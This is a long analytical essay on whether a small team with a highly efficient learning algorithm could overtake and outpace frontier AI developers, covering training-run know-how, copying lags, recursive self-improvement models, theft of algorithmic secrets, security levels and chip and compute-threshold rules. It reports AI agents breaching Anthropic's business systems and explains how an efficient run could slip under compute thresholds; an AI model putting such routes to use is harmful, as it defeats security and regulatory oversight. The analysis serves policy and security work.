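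The laboratory tried to avoid passing tacit knowledge to the physicists. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that no one would give anything away by looking surprised. But they had help from the laboratory's unclassified computing service, and they were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not known at the start. The Nuclear Museum reports that two reviewers, using better programs, disagreed with some of the team's calculations, though censors have removed most of the details.

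Nobody built the weapon, so the experiment provides little evidence about the skills needed to build one. The plant to make the plutonium was estimated to cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. A few clever people could work out the idea, but carrying it out required an industry. This is compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's findings.

This history gives some reason to think a small AI team could work out the ideas it needs. But the physicists were rediscovering something that already existed, and they had twenty years of related publications to read, while a team looking for a simple core of general intelligence can't be sure that one exists. On the other hand, much of the work of building an AI system is writing software, which other people can copy exactly, unlike a machinist's skill.

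### What happens during a large training run

Published records of training runs show what the unwritten skills in AI are. In late 2021 Meta set out to match GPT-3, and it later released the engineers' logbook. The team knew GPT-3's design and largely followed its published settings. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the run used 992 chips and took about two months, although the calculations alone would have taken only about five weeks. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team took more than 100 machines out of service.

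The model's error also shot up several times. The engineers would return to a saved copy, make the weight adjustments smaller and try again. They once switched to a different optimiser, but progress stalled and they switched back. In the end their model was roughly as good as GPT-3. Like the Soviet physicists, they had a description of the design and didn't need to invent it, but they still had to work out how to make it work.

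Engineers later wrote software to do much of this work. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Only three incidents required significant manual work, according to Tom's Hardware.

Hugging Face's account of SmolLM3 shows which skills are harder to automate. The team had trained several models before, and its small experiments had gone well. Within hours of starting the full run on 384 chips, training slowed sharply because the storage system couldn't hold all 24 terabytes of data at once. The engineers moved the data, but the slowdowns continued. They traced these to a program that kept an index of the training text. The index grew with the planned length of the run, so the earlier experiments were too short to reveal the problem.

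The engineers replaced that program and started again. Everything looked normal for two days, but after training on a trillion tokens, they noticed the new model was doing worse than an older one with little more than half as many weights. They had divided each copy of the model between two chips, and a mistake in the code had given both chips the same random starting numbers. They fixed it by adding one line of code and making a small change to another. They then restarted from the beginning, losing computing worth about $70,000 at $3 a chip-hour.

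The model's error had been falling steadily, so the team noticed the problem only because it had saved copies of an older model at the same stages of training. It then found the cause within a day because it had already tested almost everything else. Anyone can now read about those habits in the playbook, but the team had an older model to compare against only because it had trained one before.

### How far recipes and AI agents have lowered the barrier

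Much of this knowledge is now public. In August 2026, Argonne National Laboratory (2026) taught supercomputer users how to keep large training runs going, including lessons from its own machines. Teams can also download training software. The widely used Megatron-LM has about 93,000 lines of code in its core, and the newer TorchTitan has about 7,000. For the later stages of training, Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes how one researcher reproduced the main steps on a single machine within weeks, mostly by following SmolLM3's recipe.

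Hugging Face now thinks that two or three people could pretrain a model like Llama 3 if they had enough computing power. BLOOM, its earlier attempt to copy GPT-3, took dozens of contributors a year. The estimate comes from people who have trained many models, and beginners would probably do worse. Lewis Tunstall, who helped write Hugging Face's training playbook, still says that most of the decisions that matter never get into the final paper (Tunstall, in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*). Even so, a lack of know-how alone would no longer stop a capable small team from training an ordinary language model, though the cost of the chips would.

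AI agents lower the barrier further. To find SmolLM3's bug, the engineers trained a smaller model with and without the suspect feature and compared the results. The agents in Prime Intellect's experiment did well at much the same kind of patient testing, and an agent could run many such comparisons overnight. Prime Intellect also pays people to build environments in which models can practise AI research, so agents are likely to get better at these jobs.

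Agents have been less reliable at making training tasks. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that people have an AI write a copy of a website and get something too buggy to use. Coding models have improved since then. A good test would be to give people who have never trained a large model a cluster and a set of agents, and compare their results with an experienced team's.

A new kind of learning algorithm would be a harder case, because neither people nor agents could have learned from earlier runs of it. If the first version did badly, its inventors would have no older model to compare it with, and might not know whether the idea was wrong or the code had a bug. Suppose each attempt to program the right idea has a 50% chance of containing a bug that hides how well the idea works. A team that tried once would wrongly abandon the idea half the time. If it wrote three independent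 versions, the chance of all three failing would be 12.5%. Agents could write the extra versions cheaply, but those versions wouldn't help if they all contained the same mistake.

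## Would a small team keep its lead?

A small team that got ahead would probably keep its lead only until a larger rival learned its idea. With recent language models, rivals have done this within months. The lead might last longer if extra computing power stopped making AI more capable, or if the team's system could improve itself faster than anyone could copy it.

### Why better methods tend to favour large developers

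Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why cheaper training doesn't necessarily help small developers catch up. They write an AI model's performance *p* as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *i* is the money a developer spends on training compute, *f*ₕ converts money into operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Cheaper hardware improves *f*ₕ and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ. Both kinds of improvement have an access effect: a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a network that labelled 93% of ImageNet's photographs correctly, and by 2021 it cost $5. Both also have a performance effect: a given budget buys better performance, so whoever spends most can reach levels that nobody has reached before.

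Suppose some new ability takes 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. A frontier developer has 10²⁶ FLOP, a medium-sized company has 10²⁵ and a small team has 10²⁴. If training becomes ten times as efficient, only the developer gets the new ability. The company needs a second tenfold gain to get it, and the team needs a third. By then the developer has the equivalent of 10²⁹ FLOP and is probably working on something else.

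This example assumes that everyone gets each improvement at the same time. A team with a secret method would be an exception, but Pilz and colleagues expect most exceptions to favour large companies, which often discover improvements first because they can hire top researchers.

### A 500-fold gain that stays secret for six months

Suppose a small team with 10²⁴ FLOP finds a method that makes training 500 times as efficient, and a developer with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute used to train Grok 4, adopts it six months later. The developer's compute grows fivefold a year, while falling prices let the team buy 1.4 times as much each year. The table shows each one's effective compute, which is the compute the old method would need to get the same result.

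| | Small team | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| When the team makes its discovery | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Six months later, when the developer adopts it | 6 × 10²⁶ | 5.6 × 10²⁹ |

The team catches up, then falls about 950-fold behind in effective compute. If effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, the team is then two and a half years behind. It would fall even further behind if the method's advantage grew with scale, as the transformer's did.

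The team would need a bigger discovery to get clearly ahead. A 50,000-fold gain would give it 100 times the developer's effective compute. If the team then stopped improving, the developer would need about 20 months of ordinary progress to catch up without the secret. But if the developer learned the secret after six months, the team would again fall 950-fold behind, so the bigger discovery would do little to extend its lead after that.

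Once the developer had working code, it could catch up almost immediately. If the code ran as fast as nanochat, 1% of the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could repeat the team's whole training run in about two days.

The developer's chips would matter less if performance had a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer improves them much. At such a ceiling, the developer could still match the team's system, though not surpass it, and could run more copies.

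The team's best chance of staying ahead might be to use its six months to make money. Suppose it has $500,000 left after training. Each copy of its system costs $9 an hour to run (the mid-range estimate for a brain-like system) and earns $100 an hour from customers, who pay at the end of each month. If the team spent all its money on running copies, it would have $5.6 million after one month, $62 million after two and almost $690 million after three. That would pay for a training run about half the size of Grok 4's.

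In the third month, however, the team would have to sell nearly seven million hours of work, about as many as 43,000 full-time employees work in a month, and competitors would notice. The team could trade in financial markets instead, which requires no customers. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a marginal speed advantage can pay off there, but a large trader would also attract attention. If the brain's computation is at the high end of the estimates, each copy would cost $900 an hour to run, and the team would lose money on every sale.

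### How long copying takes

Reasoning models are a recent example of an idea that other companies copied from OpenAI. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, the full model in December. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after the preview, and let anyone download its weights.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that R1 had good mathematics scores but nobody used it for economically valuable work. They consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two open models from 2026, good enough for many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic's models so profitable.

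Comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models gives a broader measure of copying time. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months in Epoch AI's earlier estimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag on some skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also found a lag in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

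| What the tests measure | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| General capability, Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, UK AI Security Institute (August 2026) | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI (October 2026) | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs, Epoch AI (September 2026) | about 7 months |
| Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The private tests may be the fairest, since developers can't tune their models to them. Even so, none of these estimates is longer than ten months.

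Companies that come later also need much less compute to reach the same score. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, slightly above Grok 4's 147.4 six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 1/86 of its speculative figure for Grok 4. A small team with 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore match Grok 4's score by using compute roughly six times as efficiently as Moonshot did, instead of 500 times as efficiently as Grok 4's developer did. But Moonshot may have had help from distillation, and by April the best closed model scored 159.4.

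These lags might be a poor guide to how long a small team could stay ahead. Moonshot and DeepSeek could question the leading models and study their answers, and were building the same general kind of network. If a small team kept its system private, rivals would have nothing to study, and a new kind of algorithm would be less familiar. The Soviet Union needed four years to copy the atomic bomb even with a detailed description. The lags are also counted from a model's release, but its developer may have used it privately for months before then. However, a small team's rivals would include OpenAI and Anthropic, which have far more chips than Moonshot.

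### Keeping a short secret

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished idea or method that raises algorithmic efficiency or makes a new ability possible. AI companies have become more careful about protecting theirs. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023. Pilz and colleagues believed that by then, improvements in efficiency were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. Rivals also learned of them through leaks or discovered them independently.

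A small team has fewer people who might leave, but each of them probably knows the whole idea. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of leaving for a rival each year. The chance that at least one person leaves within six months is then about 26% for a team of 12 and 54% for a team of 30. A large company has many more departures, but most of its employees know only part of what it does.

Rivals could learn a short idea from a former employee, who couldn't remember trillions of weights but could easily remember Muon's 15 lines or the trick of adding "Wait" to a model's reasoning. They might not even need the employee's help. The physicists in the Livermore experiment knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and rivals who saw a convincing demonstration of a new AI system would likewise know that an unknown method works and is worth looking for. They would look harder if the system was obviously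 running on very few chips.

This gives the team a difficult choice. It needs investors or customers to pay for more chips, but they will want to see what the system can do. If the team shows nobody, it has to manage with the chips it has.

The small team could also sell itself to a large company, as AlexNet's inventors did. Researchers who wanted to see how far their method could go would have a good reason to sell, since the buyer might give them 500 times as much compute. The jump in capability would still be sudden, but the large company would make it.

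### When would the system's own research be self-sustaining?

The team might stay ahead after rivals learn its first secret if its system has already discovered more. The most extreme version of this is recursive self-improvement, in which a system that can do all the work of an AI researcher finds a more efficient algorithm. The same chips can then run more copies of the system, which find the next improvement sooner.

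Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that such a loop could run away without any new chips. Better algorithms get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ideas, so the result depends on whether the extra copies more than make up for this. The condition is

*r* > 1

where *r* is the number of times the efficiency of the software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. If it is below 1, each takes longer.

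If research speed is proportional to the number of copies, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes six months. With *r* = 2, the next three take about 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months, so the system becomes 16 times as efficient in about 15 months. With *r* = 0.5, the next three take 12, 24 and 48 months, and the same gain takes seven and a half years.

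Eth and Davidson think the evidence on past software progress is consistent with a self-sustaining loop. Training a system from scratch takes months, and many experiments need a lot of compute, but they believe there may be ways around both obstacles. In a follow-up, Davidson and Houlden guess there is about a 60% chance that such a loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Three years of progress at 15-fold a year is a factor of about 3,400, which would more than make up for a 500-fold gap in compute if the rival made no such progress.

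The need for experiments could stop the loop. Whitfill and Wu describe the speed at which algorithmic efficiency *A* improves as

speed = *θ* × *A*^φ × *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ

where *θ* is a constant and *F* is the research effort that comes from research compute *K* and labour *L*, including the work of AI copies. A φ below 1 means that proportional gains get harder to find as algorithms improve. A λ below 1 means that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. If labour can readily replace compute, the loop runs away when φ + λ > 1, which is another way of writing *r* > 1.

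If labour can't replace compute, the team's fixed supply of chips limits *F*, however many copies it runs. The loop could then cause an explosion only if φ were above 1. But in that case a fixed number of human researchers could have caused one by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

For a simple example in which labour and compute don't replace each other well, let

*F* = 2*KL* / (*K* + *L*)

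With one unit each of labour and compute, *F* is 1, and even unlimited labour can't raise it above 2. A developer with 500 units of compute could get it up to 1,000. If labour and compute were good substitutes, a small team could do much better by running more copies of its AI. Whitfill and Wu give two estimates of the elasticity of substitution, one implying that labour and compute are good substitutes (2.58) and the other that they aren't (−0.10). Both estimates come from the same 27 yearly observations of four companies, so there is little reason yet to be confident in either.

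If the team's secret method were 500 times as efficient as the developer's, the team could test ideas on equally capable systems with a five-hundredth of the compute. It could therefore run about as many of these experiments as the developer, despite having far fewer chips. It would lose this advantage as soon as the developer used the same method.

People could also be the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates the most research that *L* human researchers can do if AI takes over a share α of their tasks and has unlimited compute:

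maximum research = *L* / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ, which is below 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do 90% of the tasks, a group using AI can do at most 100 times what its people could do alone. A ten-person team could then do up to the work of 1,000 researchers, while a company with 1,000 researchers could do up to the work of 100,000. The limit disappears when AI can do every task. A small team would therefore benefit most from automating the last few tasks, and a system that still needed people for them would be more useful to a large company.

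*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds two possible bottlenecks, the compute to run AI researchers and the compute to train their successors, and a small team would be short of both.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Large companies have started to use AI in this way, although it is hard to tell how much it helps. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

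*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

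Outsiders can't check most of the reasons for these conclusions. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it contained "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic evidently believes that even a description of its research would help competitors, which suggests that such secrets are hard to keep.

Some people who follow the field closely didn't expect such a large effect. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt, who argued with Byrnes about brain-like AI, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

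Google DeepMind's new head also credits recursive self-improvement for the recent gains in its Gemini models, according to the Chinese outlet DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab. The remark is weaker evidence than METR's assessment because it is an executive's view of the company's own products. METR is an outside organisation and examined internal data.

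### Many chips or a better algorithm?

Acceleration of this kind mostly helps companies that already have many chips. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the speed of overall progress takes a much larger speedup in labour. Training compute also contributes to progress, so if its growth doesn't change, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their algorithms. If labour and compute matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the two- to threefold gain, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's employees informally report a speedup of about 12-fold.

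By the same reasoning, once a small team and a developer had the same method, a team with a five-hundredth of the developer's compute for experiments would need 500 times the developer's labour to keep up. It would in fact have less labour than the developer, because AI researchers also run on chips. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute to run their models as outsiders do. The companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. A team that uses AI agents to help find the core therefore has weaker agents, and far fewer of them, than its largest competitors.

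Faster progress would also make any one discovery less valuable. If progress doubled in speed, from 15-fold to 225-fold a year, a 500-fold gain would equal just over one year of growth in effective compute instead of 2.3 years. AI researchers could probably help a rival copy the idea sooner.

The newcomer has the best chance of keeping its lead if its algorithm is a much better researcher than anything the large companies have, and each improvement speeds up the next before they find out. In the earlier example, the team was about 950-fold behind once the developer adopted its method, so it would need about ten more doublings of efficiency that the developer didn't know about to match the developer. Even with *r* = 2, the first doubling would have to take less than eight weeks for all ten to fit into six months. A full training run would take 140 days at AlphaStar's pace, so the team would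 have to improve its system without retraining it from scratch, or find ways to make training much faster very early on.

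## Would a short core be easy to steal, and could rules contain it?

A short learning algorithm would be much easier to steal than a frontier model's weights, because one person could remember it. A thief would still need chips, data and engineers to use it, so it would be worth most to a large company or a government. Governments can restrict who gets large numbers of chips, but such rules would do little to contain an algorithm that needs only a few chips.

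### What a thief gains

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring and without paying for training. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research institute RAND (2024) cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train but less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run. RAND also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

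An algorithmic secret is valuable to a thief for what they can build with it, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make the model more helpful. Anyone who had stolen this method before its inventors published it would have had no finished model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on.

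| | Frontier model's weights | Training code | Algorithmic secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical size | About a terabyte | A few megabytes or less | From a sentence to tens of thousands of lines of code |
| What the thief can do at once | Run the model | Start a training run | Nothing, until someone turns it into code |
| What else the thief needs | Chips to run it | Many more chips, data and engineers | The same, plus time to write the code |
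| How long it stays valuable | Until better models are easy to get | Until better methods replace it | Until other people discover it or find something better |

A thief who takes a model's weights also learns some of its design from their structure. But someone who knows exactly how a company trained its model still has to repeat the training to get the weights.

How much a stolen idea helps depends on what the thief already has. Suppose the idea makes training 500 times as efficient at every scale. A thief with only $25,000 to spend on computing, which buys 10²² FLOP at nanochat's price, could train a model that would otherwise take 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. But a thief with a frontier developer's chips could train one far beyond anything that exists. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief who can't use an idea might sell it to someone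 who can, so a stolen core could soon reach the organisations with the most chips.

Some stolen ideas take hardly any computing power to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out methods that improve a finished model, because small teams or even individuals could apply them to models that anyone can download. Adding "Wait" to a model's reasoning is a harmless example. A new learning algorithm would take more computing power, because the thief would have to train a system with it from scratch.

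### Why limits on outgoing data protect only the weights

One way to protect weights is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold them, so that copying the weights out would take too long. RAND suggests physical limits like this against the most capable attackers. A megabyte of code takes a millionth as long to send as a terabyte of weights (8 × 10⁶ bits compared with 8 × 10¹²). The last column of the table is for code as short as Muon's central function.

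| Speed of the connection | 1 terabyte of weights | 1 megabyte of code | 15 lines of code (about 600 bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 0.008 seconds | 5 millionths of a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 8 seconds | 0.005 seconds |
| 10 kilobits a second | 25 years | 13 minutes | Half a second |

A company that sells access to its model can slow its outgoing connection only so far, because it has to send customers the model's answers. If it sends them a million tokens a second, at about five characters each, it needs roughly 38 megabits a second. At that rate, a terabyte could be sent in two and a half days. If the company would notice anything that added more than 1% to its traffic, a thief would need about eight months to take the terabyte undetected, and by then the company might have a better model. At the same rate, the thief could take a megabyte of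 code in 21 seconds, so a limit loose enough to serve customers wouldn't protect the code.

A short idea can be stolen without a network connection. RAND notes that an engineer can carry a model's design out of the building in their head. Byrnes's upper estimate of how fast people learn was 100 bits a second. At that rate, memorising a terabyte would take 2,500 years, a megabyte 22 hours and 15 lines less than a minute.

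The weights of a brain-like system might also be easier to steal than a frontier model's. By Byrnes's estimates, they would be at most 10 to 100 gigabytes, which would take 22 hours to nine days to transfer over a one-megabit-per-second connection. If that is right, a small team would have to guard both a short algorithm and an unusually small set of weights. A thief who got the weights could then skip the $2.5 million training run.

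### Security levels

RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, introduced five security levels for AI companies, each defined by the attackers a company should be able to stop. The levels let companies and governments discuss what a company's precautions would achieve. After a workshop and interviews involving 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same levels to algorithmic secrets. A company first has to protect its model weights to a suitable level, then add measures for its secrets.

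| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it takes to protect secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Amateurs, and others less capable than organised criminals | Ordinary good practice |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Formal limits on who may know each secret, monitoring of unusual behaviour, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Networks cut off from the outside, shielded rooms, limits on travel and remote work |
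| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Government-style vetting, nobody with access to more than one top secret, perhaps living quarters on site |

The main precaution at the higher levels is to divide the secrets so that few people know all of them. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of a leak that year is 63% if 1,000 employees know the secret and 2% if 20 do. But a company can't usefully divide a 15-line idea, and a team of 12 could hardly write and test the program if most of them didn't know how it worked.

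Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. Some of the experts said that an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or party conversation. A small team has fewer people to overhear but would also have little money for shielded rooms. Protecting an idea at level 5 can take years of preparation and probably requires government help.

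Level 4 also rules out AI coding assistants that run on someone else's computers. A team that used Claude or GPT to help write its core would send the secret to a frontier developer's servers. Even if the developer had promised not to look, the team would have to trust that promise and the developer's security. The team could instead run an open model on its own chips, but that assistant would be somewhat weaker.

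The experts mostly agreed that such measures would improve security and slow researchers down, but they disagreed about whether the measures were worth it. They largely agreed that insiders and human spies were a primary risk. People with a background in intelligence mostly considered advanced physical security essential against foreign states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that it was worth the money.

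Companies don't publish enough detail for outsiders to check which level they have reached. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already take the precautions at levels 1 and 2. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most are finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few perhaps starting level 4. In 2024 RAND thought that it wasn't yet feasible to protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop.

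Some groups have begun that work. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first released in 2026, sets out requirements for data centres at level 5, and a task force is developing prototypes. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, security teams at AI companies want better protection but are trying not to slow development. The same article notes that most known frontier models from China have open weights, so nobody needs to steal them.

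### The Google engineer and the Anthropic intrusion

The best-documented theft of AI secrets so far involved technology for running many chips together. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips, the network equipment that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding was founding an AI company in China at the time and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

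In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would do so. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions, but the theft convictions stood. Chhabria found no indication that Ding's Chinese colleagues were affiliated with the government or that Ding intended to give the secrets to any official (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). In September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

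These secrets would have been little use to a small team, because they explain how to build something that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Google also detected and reported the copying, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. But someone who remembered a short algorithm would have no files to upload, and a court would have to decide whether they had stolen the idea or thought of it themselves. The legal process was also slow compared with AI progress. Prosecutors first charged Ding almost two years after the copying began, and he was sentenced two and a half years after that. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, even a very valuable secret could be obsolete by the time a court punishes the thief.

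The October 2026 intrusion into Anthropic's business systems was much faster. AI agents belonging to Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up, got in through other companies' software in less than 12 hours, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), a Peruvian article based on Washington Post reporting.

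Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had seen a limited set of internal information about computer systems, sales and human resources. It said the intruders had not reached its model weights, its source code or users' conversations with Claude. It had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, blocked the access the same day, and found no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating what the intrusion meant for national security.

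Neither article reports that the agents found any research secrets. But researchers might describe a new idea in meeting transcripts and chat messages, so a company can lose the idea even if its source code stays safe. RAND's levels depend on how capable the attackers are, and capable attackers used to be scarce. If AI agents let a small company do what once took a team of experts, a developer will need stronger precautions to stop the same people.

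### Rules that limit chips

Governments find chips easier to control than ideas. A large training run needs thousands of expensive machines in buildings with their own power supplies, and only a few companies make the best chips. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. Some of those companies responded by using chips in other countries over the internet.

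A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop them. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says the rule is intended to prevent anyone from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that already did so have 90 days to get a licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

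The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the limit equals about 760 H100s. At nanochat's speed per chip, 760 H100s do 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

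| Training run | FLOP | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's 30 years of learning, mid-range estimate | 10²⁴ | 6 weeks |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 60 years |

The limit would therefore seriously hinder anyone using today's methods to match a frontier developer. But a team with a brain-like algorithm could stay below it and finish training in six weeks. The rule isn't aimed at such a team, and doesn't apply to one based in, say, London or California.

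The rule also formally abolished an export-control category for AI model weights. The previous administration had created the category in January 2025 as part of regulations that the Commerce Department announced in May it wouldn't enforce. American export policy therefore now relies more on controlling the chips used to make a model than on controlling the finished model.

The chip rule may slow Moonshot down considerably. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said the company expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its latest major model would then be at least six months old on average, up from three. If each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before, Moonshot's average lag would grow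 by at least three months.

Z.ai is in a similar position. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November. One person told the newspaper that American companies' measures against distillation had helped delay it, and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is based on an older model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is right, a shortage of chips has not stopped Z.ai from improving its models, and may have given it another reason to look for efficient methods.

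These reports come from unnamed sources, and the rule had been in force for only a week. The companies they cover use much the same methods as their American rivals. The reports suggest that limits on chips and distillation can delay such companies by months, but they provide no evidence about a team that needs neither the chips nor distillation.

### How a fixed threshold weakens

Lawmakers can also use training compute to define which models a law covers. For example, a law might require safety tests for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This is simple to apply because a developer can calculate the figure before training begins. But a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models with the abilities that lawmakers had in mind.

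If training becomes *g* times as efficient each year, a run that uses *T* FLOP after *t* years can do what once took

*T* × *g*ᵗ

To keep covering the same abilities, lawmakers would have to divide the FLOP threshold by *g* every year. The table uses *g* = 3, the average yearly gain for language models up to 2023.

| Years after the law passes | What a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is worth in the original methods | Threshold that would cover the original abilities |
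|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁸ | 4.1 × 10²³ |

At this rate, after about 18 months a developer could train a model as good as Grok 4 without reaching the threshold. After a little over four years, abilities that originally took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁴. Chips would also be cheaper by then. If a dollar bought 1.4 times as much compute each year, training a model with those abilities would cost about $600,000 instead of the original $250 million.

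Lawmakers can't simply legislate a yearly reduction in the threshold, because nobody knows the right rate. With a gain of 1.57-fold a year, the threshold should fall to about 10²⁵ FLOP after five years, but with a tenfold gain it should fall to 10²¹. Some ideas also benefit large developers more than small ones, so developers with small budgets may take longer to reach a given ability than the table implies.

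A fixed compute threshold also covers more ordinary models as developers increase their training compute. The law might eventually apply to dozens of them while missing an efficient model with unusual abilities.

A sudden discovery would be harder for the law to handle than steady progress. If one idea made training 500 times as efficient, a model that used to take 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁴ FLOP, and lawmakers would have no time to respond. They might not know that anything had changed, since the team would not have to report a run so far below the threshold.

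### Lower limits, secrecy, tests or open publication

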